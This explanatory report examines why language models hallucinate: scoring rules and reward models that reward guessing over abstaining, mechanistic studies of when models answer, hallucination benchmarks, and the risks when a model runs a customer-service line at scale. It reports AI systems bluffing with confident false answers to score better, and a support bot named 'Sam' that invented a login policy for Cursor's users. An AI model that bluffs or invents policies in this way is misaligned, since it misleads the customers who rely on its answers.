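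Kalai and colleagues examined how ten influential tests used by developers score abstaining, including well-known tests of mathematics, programming and scientific knowledge. Nine give no credit for it. The exception is WildBench, in which another language model grades replies on a ten-point scale. Even under its instructions, "I don't know" could score 3 or 4, while a fair answer with some hallucinations could score 5 or 6.

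These scores affect a model's ranking, and developers also use them to choose training data, model designs and training methods. A method that turns wrong answers into abstentions doesn't improve plain accuracy, and if it also turns a few lucky guesses into abstentions, it appears to make the model worse.

Results from two small OpenAI models show how scoring by accuracy alone can reward guessing. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short and mostly obscure factual questions, o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and hardly ever abstained. The newer GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong, because it abstained on most questions. o4-mini is the better model by accuracy alone, but if each right answer added one point and each error subtracted one, it would score −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini about −5. When the instructions told both models that only right answers would count and that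 they should guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini gained some correct answers from guesses it had previously withheld and moved slightly ahead, with 21.8% right against 20.2% for o4-mini.

Human ratings may also encourage models to bluff. Much of post-training relies on a reward model, a program trained on human ratings to predict which answers people prefer. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), reward models inherit the raters' frequent preference for confident, fluent answers over hedged ones. This incentive would remain even if every public test penalised errors.

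The proof behind the scoring argument is mathematically trivial, as Kalai and colleagues say themselves, but whether scoring explains most of the remaining hallucination is much less certain. People outside the companies can't easily see how much leaderboards influence developers when they choose between two versions of a model. The release of GPT-5-mini is some evidence against the strongest version of the claim, because the model had lower headline accuracy than its predecessor but made far fewer errors, so OpenAI was evidently willing to accept a worse score. Three of the paper's four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, and an explanation that spreads the blame across the whole field's tests suits the company fairly well, though that doesn't make it wrong.

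### Testing a simple remedy under different rules

The experiment in the *Nature* paper tests whether the scoring rule would lead a developer to adopt or reject a remedy for hallucination. In this remedy, the model answers the question twice, independently, and compares the two answers. If it judges them consistent, it gives the first one. Otherwise it says "I don't know".

Kalai and colleagues tried this in February 2026 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows the results when the questions didn't mention scoring. The error rates were calculated from the published scores, so they may be off by a point.

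| Model | Right, without remedy | Right, with remedy | Wrong, without remedy | Wrong, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The remedy removed about two-thirds of the errors for three of the models and a third for the fourth. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the same answers are scored with a one-point penalty for each error, the remedy raises all four models' scores, with GPT-5's rising from 0.05 to 0.28.

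Kalai and colleagues then stated the scoring rule in each question, an approach they call an "open rubric". With a stated penalty of one point, the remedy again raised all four scores, from 0.46 to 0.55 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.14 to 0.17 for Claude Opus 4.5. Stating the penalty also helped without the remedy, raising Grok 4's score under a one-point penalty from 0.02 to 0.22.

When the stated penalty for errors was zero, the remedy also raised accuracy slightly, by one or two points. The paper relies on this result to conclude that open rubrics favour the remedy throughout. But abstaining makes no sense when errors carry no penalty, so here the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of using the procedure that had lowered accuracy before. The comparison therefore shows that a model that knows the rules can use a second answer well under any of them, but not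 that abstaining no longer lowers accuracy.

The models were also badly overconfident. In all but one case they abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly often enough. Without the remedy, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions.

The experiment shows that the rule changes which version wins, but no model in it was trained under an open rubric. It therefore does not show how far hallucination would fall if developers trained and selected models this way for a year or two. Kalai and colleagues call the experiment stylised and acknowledge that people seldom state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A caller asking about her router, for example, does not say that a wrong answer would be three times as bad as a right one would be good. The company could say this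 for her in the system prompt, where the preprint suggests putting such instructions. But it would have to decide how bad a wrong answer is, and the results at 3 and 9 points suggest that the model would follow the instruction only loosely.

### How a model comes to answer anyway

The incentives explain why a tendency to guess might survive training. Other researchers have examined the internal workings of models to find what determines whether a model answers or abstains.

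Anthropic reported in 2025 that declining to answer was roughly the default in one of its Claude models, and that internal features responding to familiar names suppressed that default. This would explain a common kind of hallucination, in which a name appeared often in the training data but the model lacks the fact requested. The familiar name suppresses the refusal, and the model gives a plausible answer instead.

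In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a language model gets a question that can't be answered. They tested ten models from five families, all small by current standards, with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Some questions had no known answer. Others came with a passage that didn't contain the answer, or with one of the necessary documents missing. These last two cases resemble a call centre's retrieval step finding the wrong page.

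Before a model writes its first token, it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score among tokens that begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among tokens that begin an abstention, such as the first token of "Don't know". A positive margin predicts that the model will answer rather than abstain. The margin's sign matched the model's behavior 97.6% of the time.

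Answerable questions had a higher margin than unanswerable ones in about 81% of random pairs, averaged across models and tests, so the models carried information about which questions they couldn't answer. But the margin was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% to 41% across models.

The researchers looked for the components responsible by attaching an adjustable gate to each component of the model and training the gates to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. They then pushed all the gates towards open in one run and towards closed in another. Most gates moved in the direction they were pushed. Components whose gates stayed open when pushed to close promote answering, and those whose gates stayed closed when pushed to open promote abstention. Together, these two groups made up a median of 5.2% of components.

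Components that promote answering tend to sit in the network's earlier layers, while many that promote abstention sit in later ones. Until about 80% of the way through the network, their combined effect favors answering, even when the model ultimately abstains. The later components are often too weak to reverse this. When the researchers amplified the answering components tenfold, the models almost never abstained wrongly. But the models still answered many unanswerable questions after the abstention components were amplified a thousandfold.

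Switching off the components that promote answering made the models answer more, which doesn't fit a simple picture of one mechanism pushing a model to answer and a weaker one holding it back. The change turned abstentions into answers in 31.7% of cases and answers into abstentions in only 3.4%. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that these components also carry much of the distinction between answerable and unanswerable questions, so a model without them can no longer tell the two apart.

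They also trained a small classifier to decide from the circuit's activity whether the model should answer. It was right 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than decisions based on the models' own margins, and it cut the rate of wrong abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. This supports the view that the models fail to use information they already have. It is also consistent with the finding by Steyvers and colleagues that internal confidence scores rank answers better than readers of the text can.

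The study covers only questions without an answer. A chatbot that misstates a policy it was given, saying 30 days instead of 14, is making a different mistake, which this circuit may not explain. Nguyen and colleagues found the same kind of circuit in two models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters, but the largest commercial models are closed to outside researchers, and nobody has shown that they work the same way.

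### The dispute over inevitability

Several mathematical papers argue that no language model can be free of hallucination. The best known is by Xu and colleagues (2024). *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) summarises their theorems as showing that any language model a computer can run will, in some possible world, hallucinate on infinitely many questions, whatever its design, training data or prompts. The theorems also imply that a model can't remove the problem by checking itself.

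Proofs of this kind typically use a diagonal argument, which lists all possible models in order and pairs each one with a question. The argument then defines the truth so that every model answers its own question wrongly. The argument is valid, but it constructs the truth specifically to defeat the models, and the right answers to questions from a telephone company's customers aren't constructed that way. It also counts any mismatch between a model's output and the truth as a hallucination, which on a strict reading includes "I don't know".

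Other papers approach the limit differently. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) presents an impossibility theorem about how models produce answers, and contrasts it with earlier arguments about the difficulty of checking facts. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts the principle but disputes its importance. The two positions are compatible, because a model could fail on infinitely many questions that together make up a tiny share of what people ask.

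Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that all language models must hallucinate. Kalai and Vempala had already warned in 2024 against reading their theorems as proof of that claim, although their paper's title may suggest it. The bounds apply to calibrated models, which pretraining produces, but post-training can give up some calibration in return for fewer falsehoods. A heading in the preprint states, in effect, that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have only been pretrained. The *Nature* version omits that phrase but still describes hallucination as an unintended outcome of training and evaluation, not an inherent defect.

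The preprint's counterexample is a program with a database of questions and answers and a calculator. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and add 3 and 8, and it answers "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's summary of the preprint, says more simply that models can abstain when they are uncertain. It adds that this may be easier for a small model than a large one. A model with no ability in Māori can decline every question in the language, while a model with a little ability has to estimate how likely its answers are to be right.

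One can object that the database program is hardly a language model, since it can't discuss anything outside its list. The preprint cites theoretical work that makes this objection more precise. For broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. If an abstention counts as a failure, some failure is inevitable. If it doesn't, a model can avoid hallucination by declining often enough, and the dispute is about how often that would be. A phone line built like the database program, for example, would never invent a refund rule, but it would pass most of its callers to a person. The *Nature* experiment gives a rough idea of the tradeoff for one crude method. For every 100 questions, Gemini 3 Pro gave 19 fewer wrong answers but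 also 10 fewer right ones, and 9 wrong answers remained. Better methods should lose fewer right answers for each wrong one they prevent. Retrieval can supply many of the missing facts, although plain accuracy scoring still rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing.

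## How often current models hallucinate

Published hallucination rates for recent language models range from a few per cent to over 70%, and one family of models can appear near both ends of that range. The rates differ partly because some tests cover well-known facts and others cover things that don't exist. Much of the remaining difference arises because researchers divide the number of false answers by different totals.

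### One set of answers, three rates

Suppose a company puts 100 questions to chatbot A, which answers 60 correctly and 10 incorrectly and abstains on 30. The 10 false answers are 10% of all its responses, 14% of the 70 answers it attempted, and 25% of the 40 questions it didn't answer correctly. Any of these can go by the name "hallucination rate". A comparison with a second chatbot shows how much the choice matters:

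| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 88 |
| Wrong | 10 | 9 |
| Abstentions | 30 | 3 |
| Wrong, as a share of all responses | 10% | 9% |
| Wrong, as a share of attempted answers | 14% | 9% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 25% | 75% |

Chatbot B gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but its rate in the bottom row is three times as high because it nearly always guesses when it doesn't know. A manager who wants to know how many callers hear something false needs the share of all responses that are wrong, while a caller deciding whether to believe an answer needs the share of attempted answers that are wrong. The bottom row shows how often a model answers anyway when it lacks the right answer, which is useful for studying guessing but easy to misread as the chance of hearing something false.

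The error rate also depends on whether claims or replies are counted. If a reply makes ten claims and one is false, the error rate is 10% by claim and 100% by reply. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses points. It asks for three facts about a person or thing and gives one point for each correct fact, or one point if the model abstains. Before adjustment for difficulty, an answer with one right fact and two wrong ones scores the same as "I don't know", although a business using the model would probably not rate them equally.

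### Obscure facts without search

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, uses the rate in the bottom row. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as business, law and health. The current version dates from October 2026. It has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, and each model gets one attempt at each question, without web search or other tools. Graders mark a response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted, so there is no separate category for a wrong guess that comes with a warning.

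In early December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy in the test, at 79%, and the highest net score (right answers minus wrong ones), at 67. These figures imply about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, so this model's rate was about 57% (12 of 21), though rounding in the published scores allows anything from 51% to 63%.

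Two of Google's Gemini 4 models had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B at 8%. A low rate doesn't prove that a model knows much, though. LFM3-1.7B is small enough to run on a phone. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, an even smaller model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate in September, 1%. By the test's definition, 99% of that model's failures were abstentions or partial answers.

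OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the opposite profile. According to Artificial Analysis, its accuracy in spring 2026 was 57%, the highest of any model in the test. arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a programmer's blog post, put its hallucination rate at 86%. If both figures describe the same setting of the model, about 37 of every 100 responses were false. The post gave rates of 28% for GLM-5.2 and 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, both Chinese models that anyone can download.

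### Conversations that need citations

People rarely ask a model just one isolated trivia question, so *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests models in conversations. Each conversation starts with one of 950 questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines or programming, and a second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. The model under test must cite a source for its factual claims, except in programming, where citations are rare.

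An automated judge then splits each reply into claims, searches for the cited sources and reads them in full where it can. It counts a claim as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist as described or doesn't support the claim. A true statement with the wrong source therefore counts as well. To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues ran 500 of the 950 conversations and checked up to five claims per reply. These are the percentages for the two models that they tested both with and without web search:

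| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research papers | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

The individual rows are more informative than the average, which mixes two units. The programming row gives the share of replies with an invented package or function, while the other rows give shares of claims. Search cut the rates sharply for research papers and medical guidelines, but the model did slightly worse with search in two of the eight comparisons.

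Search was much better at preventing invented sources than at making models describe real sources correctly. On research questions, it cut GPT-5.2's rate of faulty references from 28.1% to 6.4%, but it cut the share of claims that the source didn't support only from 73.8% to 51.6%. One cause was that many papers exist mainly as PDF files, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. A call centre can avoid this problem by putting the text of its policies in the prompt, though the model may still misread them.

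Errors also carried over from one turn to the next. In the subjects that required citations, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on, and between 3% and 20% of the faulty references in a model's first reply reappeared later. In programming, rates fell, apparently because the follow-up questions were narrower. Both patterns seem possible on a phone call. A model that has wrongly mentioned a 30-day return period may build on that error. A caller who starts with "something's wrong with my bill" and ends with one disputed charge makes the task easier.

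These rates come from deliberately difficult questions and from models that newer ones have since replaced. The judge is also imperfect. It agreed with human annotators on whether a source supported a claim 87.9% of the time, while the two annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. Fan and colleagues cite a much lower rate, around 1%, for OpenAI's GPT-5 family on LongFact, which tests well-documented topics. On HalluHard, the rates for versions of GPT-5 were between 65% and 85%, also without search.

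### Invented packages and invented terms

A software package is a ready-made component that programmers install by name. Public registries list every name in use, so programmers can check almost perfectly whether a model has made one up. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave five models about 40,000 programming requests each and checked the package names in their answers against the live registries. Between 3.63% and 5.02% of the package mentions were of packages that didn't exist when the model answered.

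GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate by this measure. But it had the lowest rate, 2.15%, when Churilov divided by all answers instead of package mentions, because it refused or returned no usable code for 31.5% of requests. The measured rates also depend heavily on how package names are checked. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper used outdated lists and counted some correct names as invented. Fixing this in the November 2026 revision lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

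Even a rate of 4% matters because an attacker can register a package under an invented name and wait for someone to install it. At least 23 of the names the models suggested had previously hosted malware, which the registries later removed.

In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) tested models on made-up terms, so no right answer existed. They generated 62,411 plausible terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry", and kept only those that appeared nowhere in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Any reply except an abstention counted as a hallucination. Across six small open models, hallucination rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. The models with low rates also tended to abstain more on real terms, so some of their advantage came from general caution.

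The wording of the question had a large effect. On average, the six models hallucinated 16.2% of the time when Jung and Gonen asked whether a term existed, and 33.4% when they asked what it meant, which assumes that it exists. Callers often make such assumptions, and a question like "When does my loyalty waiver run out?" is riskier for the company than "Do you have a loyalty waiver?"

Obscure real things may be harder for models to handle than invented ones. In a side experiment, Fan and colleagues found that models abstained more often on fictitious artworks and papers than on real but little-known ones. They suggest that a model has seen traces of the obscure items, so a guess might be right, and the usual way of scoring tests rewards guessing. If so, a model could have more trouble with a discontinued tariff that a few old web pages mention than with one the caller made up.

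Full Fact's daily test uses questions closer to what the public asks, from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support. Its fact checkers scored the answers for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. None of the chatbots repeated the core misinformation associated with the more sensitive questions. A more common weakness was presenting outdated information as current or missing a policy change.

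### Right once or right every time

All of these rates are averages, so they don't show whether errors are random or predictable, which matters to a company. Suppose two automated agents each handle 90% of requests correctly. One has a 10% chance of failing on any request. The other always succeeds on nine types of request and always fails on the tenth. The company can find the tenth type and send those requests to staff, but it can't do this for the agent that fails at random.

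The tau-bench family of tests measures this difference on customer-service work. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), one language model plays a customer and another plays the company's agent, which has a written policy to follow and tools for looking up and changing records. The score depends on whether the database ends up in the right state. The retail part has 115 tasks, including cancellations, returns and address changes, in a fictional shop with 500 customers and 1,000 orders. Seven of the agent's 15 tools can change the records, according to *CAST* (2026), a paper on training such agents.

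To measure reliability, Yao and colleagues run each task several times and calculate the chance that *k* tries all succeed. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* tries, the estimate for that task is:

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* tries from *n*. An agent that succeeds in 6 of 8 tries has a 75% success rate on a single try, but its pass^4 is 15/70, or 21%. The final score is the average over all tasks. The agent that fails at random would have an expected pass^4 of 0.9⁴, or 66%, while the one that always fails on the same type of request would still score 90%.

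In 2024, agents built on leading models such as GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks, and in retail they succeeded on all eight tries less than 25% of the time. Those models are long out of date, and the tests have changed too. *MUA-RL* (2025) explains that in the telecom part of the second version, the customer can also take actions, as in real technical support. A third version has a banking part in which the agent must search a large, disorganised collection of documents. By December 2026, Artificial Analysis had moved both to its list of legacy tests, and neither counts towards its overall ranking of models.

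An agent can fail these tests without hallucinating. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists policy violations, unfinished transactions and misunderstood requests among the typical failures, along with incorrect information. Conversely, comparing databases can miss a false statement that leaves the records unchanged. For example, an agent could process a return correctly but give the customer the wrong refund date.

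*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study by Google researchers, tested how consistently 18 models answer 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The strictest score is the chance that a model answers all four variants in a family correctly on four tries each, 16 answers in all.

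The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. On the strict score they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Rojas (2026) points out in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the leader wasn't a Google model, so the exam doesn't appear to favour its maker. Each of the five gave at least one correct answer out of 16 in every family, so they failed because they were inconsistent, not because they couldn't do the task.

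The drop from 97% to 86% is smaller than it would be if errors were independent. A model with a 3% chance of error on each answer would then get all 16 right 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). Errors must therefore cluster in certain families of questions. This is fairly good news for deployers, whose staff can look for the clusters.

The exam's results apply only partly to a phone line. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and a phone line has no pictures. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one model in their trial panel had answered wrongly, so the exam overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general. Individual human testers answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but they were not asked to answer each one correctly 16 times.

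### Changes since 2024

Models have improved most clearly in their knowledge of obscure facts. When Artificial Analysis launched its test in late 2025, only four of 40 models gave more right answers than wrong ones, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, and the best net score was 13. By September 2026 the best score on the same version was 44. The December score of 67 comes from the revised test, which drops the questions that had become too easy and so lowers most models' scores. The real gain is therefore probably larger than the difference in scores. Models score almost identically on the test's public and private questions, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the gain.

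On the first of those dates, the most accurate model was Claude Fable 5.1, which answered 67% of the questions correctly and about 24% incorrectly. By the second, it was Fable 5.2, which answered 79% correctly and about 12% incorrectly, even though the questions had become harder.

Package names show less progress. In a 2024 study that used the same requests, commercial models invented an average of 5.2% of the packages they mentioned, and the best one invented 3.59%. The best rate in Churilov's study was almost the same, at 3.63%. Downloadable models averaged 21.7% in 2024, and the only one in Churilov's study, DeepSeek V3.2, had a rate of 4.80%, so the weaker models seem to have caught up while the best rate has barely changed. However, Churilov tested several smaller or cheaper models and ran GPT-5.4-mini with minimal reasoning, so the largest models of late 2026 may do better.

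*HalluWorld* (2026) offers similar evidence. On the hardest settings of its artificial grid world, OpenAI's older o3 hallucinated 15.5% of the time, compared with 17.1% for GPT-5.5 and 17.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. The differences are small, and several models had already done badly on these settings. Still, a year of rapid progress in mathematics and programming produced no obvious gain here. Models have learned more facts, and some have become much readier to abstain, but they seem to be improving more slowly at describing a given source or situation accurately, which matters more for a phone line that works from company documents.

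### From a test to a phone line

Test designers look for questions that models get wrong, because a test that every model passes can't rank them. Callers mostly ask about bills, deliveries and opening hours, so a deployed chatbot with good documents should do better than most of these rates suggest. But it also has to handle poor transcription, vague questions and contradictory policies, which most of the tests leave out. Each task in the original tau-bench was designed to have a single correct outcome, unlike many real complaints.

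Instructions alone can change the hallucination rate severalfold. *Calling the AI bluff*, a September 2026 test by the AI services marketplace Earn Honest Dollar, had 16 models extract details such as prices and authors from web pages. The scored pages lacked the requested detail but contained a decoy, such as an old price. The models filled in a false value 70.7% of the time, but only 20.2% of the time when the instructions told them to leave missing fields empty and not to guess. Gemini 3.8 Flash went from 14 errors on 36 pages to one. The results for individual models are rough because the test used few pages and was run only once, but the overall drop is too large to be chance.

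Even the ranking of models may change from one setting to another. On requests that Churilov took from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask each other questions, GPT-5.4-mini invented the smallest share of package names, under 2%. On requests written by a language model, its share was 5% to 6%, the highest or tied for the highest.

The rate in service depends on the mix of questions. It is the sum, over all types of question, of each type's share of calls multiplied by its error rate. Here is an example with invented numbers:

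| Type of question | Share of calls | Chance of a false answer | False answers per 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, with a clear answer in the policy | 90% | 1% | 9 |
| A detail the policy barely covers | 8% | 10% | 8 |
| About an offer that doesn't exist | 2% | 40% | 8 |

The overall rate is 2.5%, and nearly two-thirds of the false answers come from the two unusual types of call, which make up a tenth of all calls. If a confusing advertisement doubled the share of both types, the rate would rise to 4% without any change in the model. A company can't learn its own mix of calls from any of the public tests.

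The company can estimate its rate by having staff check a random sample of replies against the policy. If they find 10 false replies in 500, the estimate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.1% to 3.6%. That is precise enough to notice a serious problem. But the sample would contain only about ten questions on offers that don't exist, too few to measure their error rate. Staff would have to search for such calls and check them separately.

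## How scale multiplies errors

A phone line that gives a false answer on 0.5% of its calls misleads five people if it takes 1,000 calls a month, and 5,000 if it takes a million. An automated line can also repeat one error to everybody who asks the same question, and the error may go on longer before anyone notices. Other companies may be using the same model and making the same mistake.

A hypothetical telephone company uses a language model to handle a million calls a month, work previously done by 500 employees taking about 2,000 calls each. At an error rate of 0.5%, the model gives 5,000 wrong answers a month, or about seven an hour, day and night. Whether this is an improvement depends on how often the employees were wrong. If they were wrong on 2% of calls, the monthly total has dropped from 20,000 to 5,000. But eliminating the queue may attract more callers, and if the volume doubles,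 the error rate has to halve to keep the total at 5,000.

### One wrong rule and 30,000 callers

Suppose 30,000 of the million calls, or 3%, concern the return period for routers. An employee who takes 2,000 calls a month and has misremembered the rule would mislead about 60 callers. If the model consistently gives the wrong period, all 30,000 callers hear it, and the line's overall error rate rises from 0.5% to about 3.5%.

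The average number of misled callers can hide this difference. Suppose each employee has a 5% chance of having the rule wrong, independently of the others, and the model also has a 5% chance:

| | 500 employees | One model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of callers misled per month | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Likely range | About 900 to 2,100 | Either 0 or 30,000 |

A company would see a reason to prefer one arrangement if it worried about its worst month instead of planning for the average one.

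Both columns are simplified. A model's output varies, so it might give the wrong period to only a fifth of the 30,000 callers. That would mislead fewer people, but staff trying to reproduce the error could easily get the right answer and conclude that the complaint was mistaken. An outdated handbook can misinform all 500 employees at once, so their errors aren't independent either. But the automated line has more shared parts like this, including the system prompt, which governs every conversation and which van der Meulen and colleagues call a "single point of failure".

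### The Cursor support bot

In April 2025, Cursor, a programming assistant from the start-up Anysphere, logged users out when they switched between devices. When they asked customer support about this, a bot named "Sam" replied by email that it was expected under a new login policy. The policy did not exist, as Goldman (2025) reported in *A customer support AI went rogue*. According to eWeek, the email described "one device per subscription" as a core security feature.

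Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* quotes a report in The Register that several users received such a reply. Anysphere's co-founder Michael Truell apologised on Reddit and wrote that customers could use Cursor on several machines. The company had recently changed its session security, and its early findings pointed to a timing fault in the software. It also began labelling AI-written support replies.

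The invented policy was plausible because it explained something users were really experiencing. Some reported cancelling their subscriptions, but Goldman doesn't report how many cancelled or how many had received the email, so the cost to the company is unknown.

Users exposed the error within days, probably largely because they were programmers who discussed the product on public forums and the invented rule worked against them. When a bot invents a rule in the customer's favour, such as a loyalty waiver, customers have no reason to complain until the company refuses to honour it.

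That delay matters because the number of people misled is the number who ask each day multiplied by the days until someone corrects the error. About 1,000 callers a day ask the invented company about router returns. The company will have misled about 3,000 people if it corrects the wrong return period after three days, and about 60,000 if it takes two months.

In a staffed call centre, inconsistent answers help to reveal errors. A caller who doubts an answer can ring again and reach a different employee, and if the two answers conflict, she knows that one is wrong. Employees also overhear and correct each other. When one model takes every call, a second call may well produce the same false answer and seem to confirm it. This is a reason to expect automated errors to last longer, though the Cursor case shows that they don't always.

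### What a thousand test calls can miss

The obvious precaution is to test the line before opening it to the public. Suppose staff check 1,000 test calls and find no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of that result is:

P(no errors in 1,000 calls) = (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰

The result falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. At the usual 95% confidence level, a clean test is therefore still compatible with a true error rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 wrong answers a month. Under the "rule of three", a handy approximation, *n* calls without an error rule out rates above 3/*n*.

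Rare errors are even harder to find. An error that occurs once in 10,000 calls affects 100 callers a month at this company, and a sample of 1,000 calls will miss it about 90% of the time.

| Test calls, all correct | Highest error rate still plausible | Wrong answers per month at that rate | Chance of missing a 1-in-10,000 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 | 90% |
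| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 | 37% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 5% |

At ten minutes a call, checking 30,000 calls would take staff 5,000 hours.

Random testing is much better at finding common errors than rare ones. If the model always gives the wrong return period for routers, a sample of 100 calls has a 95% chance of including at least one affected call. But a rare error can be more serious than a common one. If one caller in 10,000 asks whether her new line will reach the emergency services during a power cut, the test will probably not include that question.

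The figures in the table also hold only if reviewers recognise every error. If they catch only 80%, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.37% after a test of 1,000 calls in which they find no errors. Test calls also have to resemble real ones, and the model has to stay the same afterwards. Van der Meulen and colleagues report that providers sometimes push significant updates without adequate notice, so what worked before may fail. After such an update, the earlier test is a poor guide to the error rate on customers' calls.

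### Two groups of callers

An overall error rate also doesn't show how errors are divided among callers. Suppose the company now counts every kind of mistake, including misheard words, and finds that 800,000 calls come from a group with a 2% error rate and 200,000 from a group with a 4% rate. The larger group experiences 16,000 errors a month and the smaller one 8,000. At the larger group's rate, the smaller group would have had 4,000, so the disparity accounts for 4,000 extra errors a month. Differences in accent or language could contribute to such a disparity.

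A company with the same rates and 10,000 calls a month would cause 40 extra errors. At both companies, one group's error rate is twice the other's. With more calls, more people are harmed and the disparity is easier to prove.

Suppose both companies review a random 1% of their calls. The small company checks 80 calls from one group and 20 from the other, and should expect one or two errors in the first set and about one in the second, too few to show whether the error rates differ. The large company checks 8,000 and 2,000 calls and finds about 160 and 80 errors. If the two groups had the same error rate, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a million samples. A regulator or a claimant with access to the same records could do this calculation too.

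The overall error rate can fall while the relative gap between groups widens. If a new model halves the larger group's error rate to 1% but leaves the smaller group's at 4%, the overall rate falls from 2.4% to 1.6%. Neither group's rate has risen, but the smaller group's is now four times the larger group's instead of twice.

### When many companies use the same model

An error can also repeat across companies when they rely on the same algorithm. Researchers call this shared reliance "algorithmic monoculture," by analogy with farmers who all plant one variety of crop and can lose it to one disease. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that monoculture can do harm even when no unexpected event makes the shared algorithm fail.

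In one hiring model, two firms take turns hiring from the same applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own staff or with a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either firm's staff. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the next name on the same list. If both use their own staff, the second firm makes a fresh judgment and may spot a good applicant whom the other overlooked. A firm that switches to the algorithm hires better people but leaves a weaker choice for its rival. Since each firm considers only its own gain, both can switch and end up with worse hires overall than before.

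Phone lines don't compete for callers in this way, so the result doesn't carry over directly. A closer fit is "outcome homogenization", in which the same people get a bad result from every decision-maker they approach. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measure it by comparing how often everyone fails the same person with how often that would happen by chance:

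homogenization = observed rate of failure by all / product of the individual failure rates

Suppose three telephone companies' systems each fail to understand 5% of callers. If the failures are independent, all three systems will fail 125 callers in a million (0.05³). If the companies use one model that fails the same callers every time, all three will fail 50,000 in a million, 400 times as many. Bommasani and colleagues found that sharing training data reliably increased homogenization, the tendency of different systems to fail the same people. Their results for sharing a foundation model were mixed.

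Companies may not fully avoid this by choosing different models, because different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on Helm, a public leaderboard, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on a second leaderboard, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

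Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even those from different companies with different architectures. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

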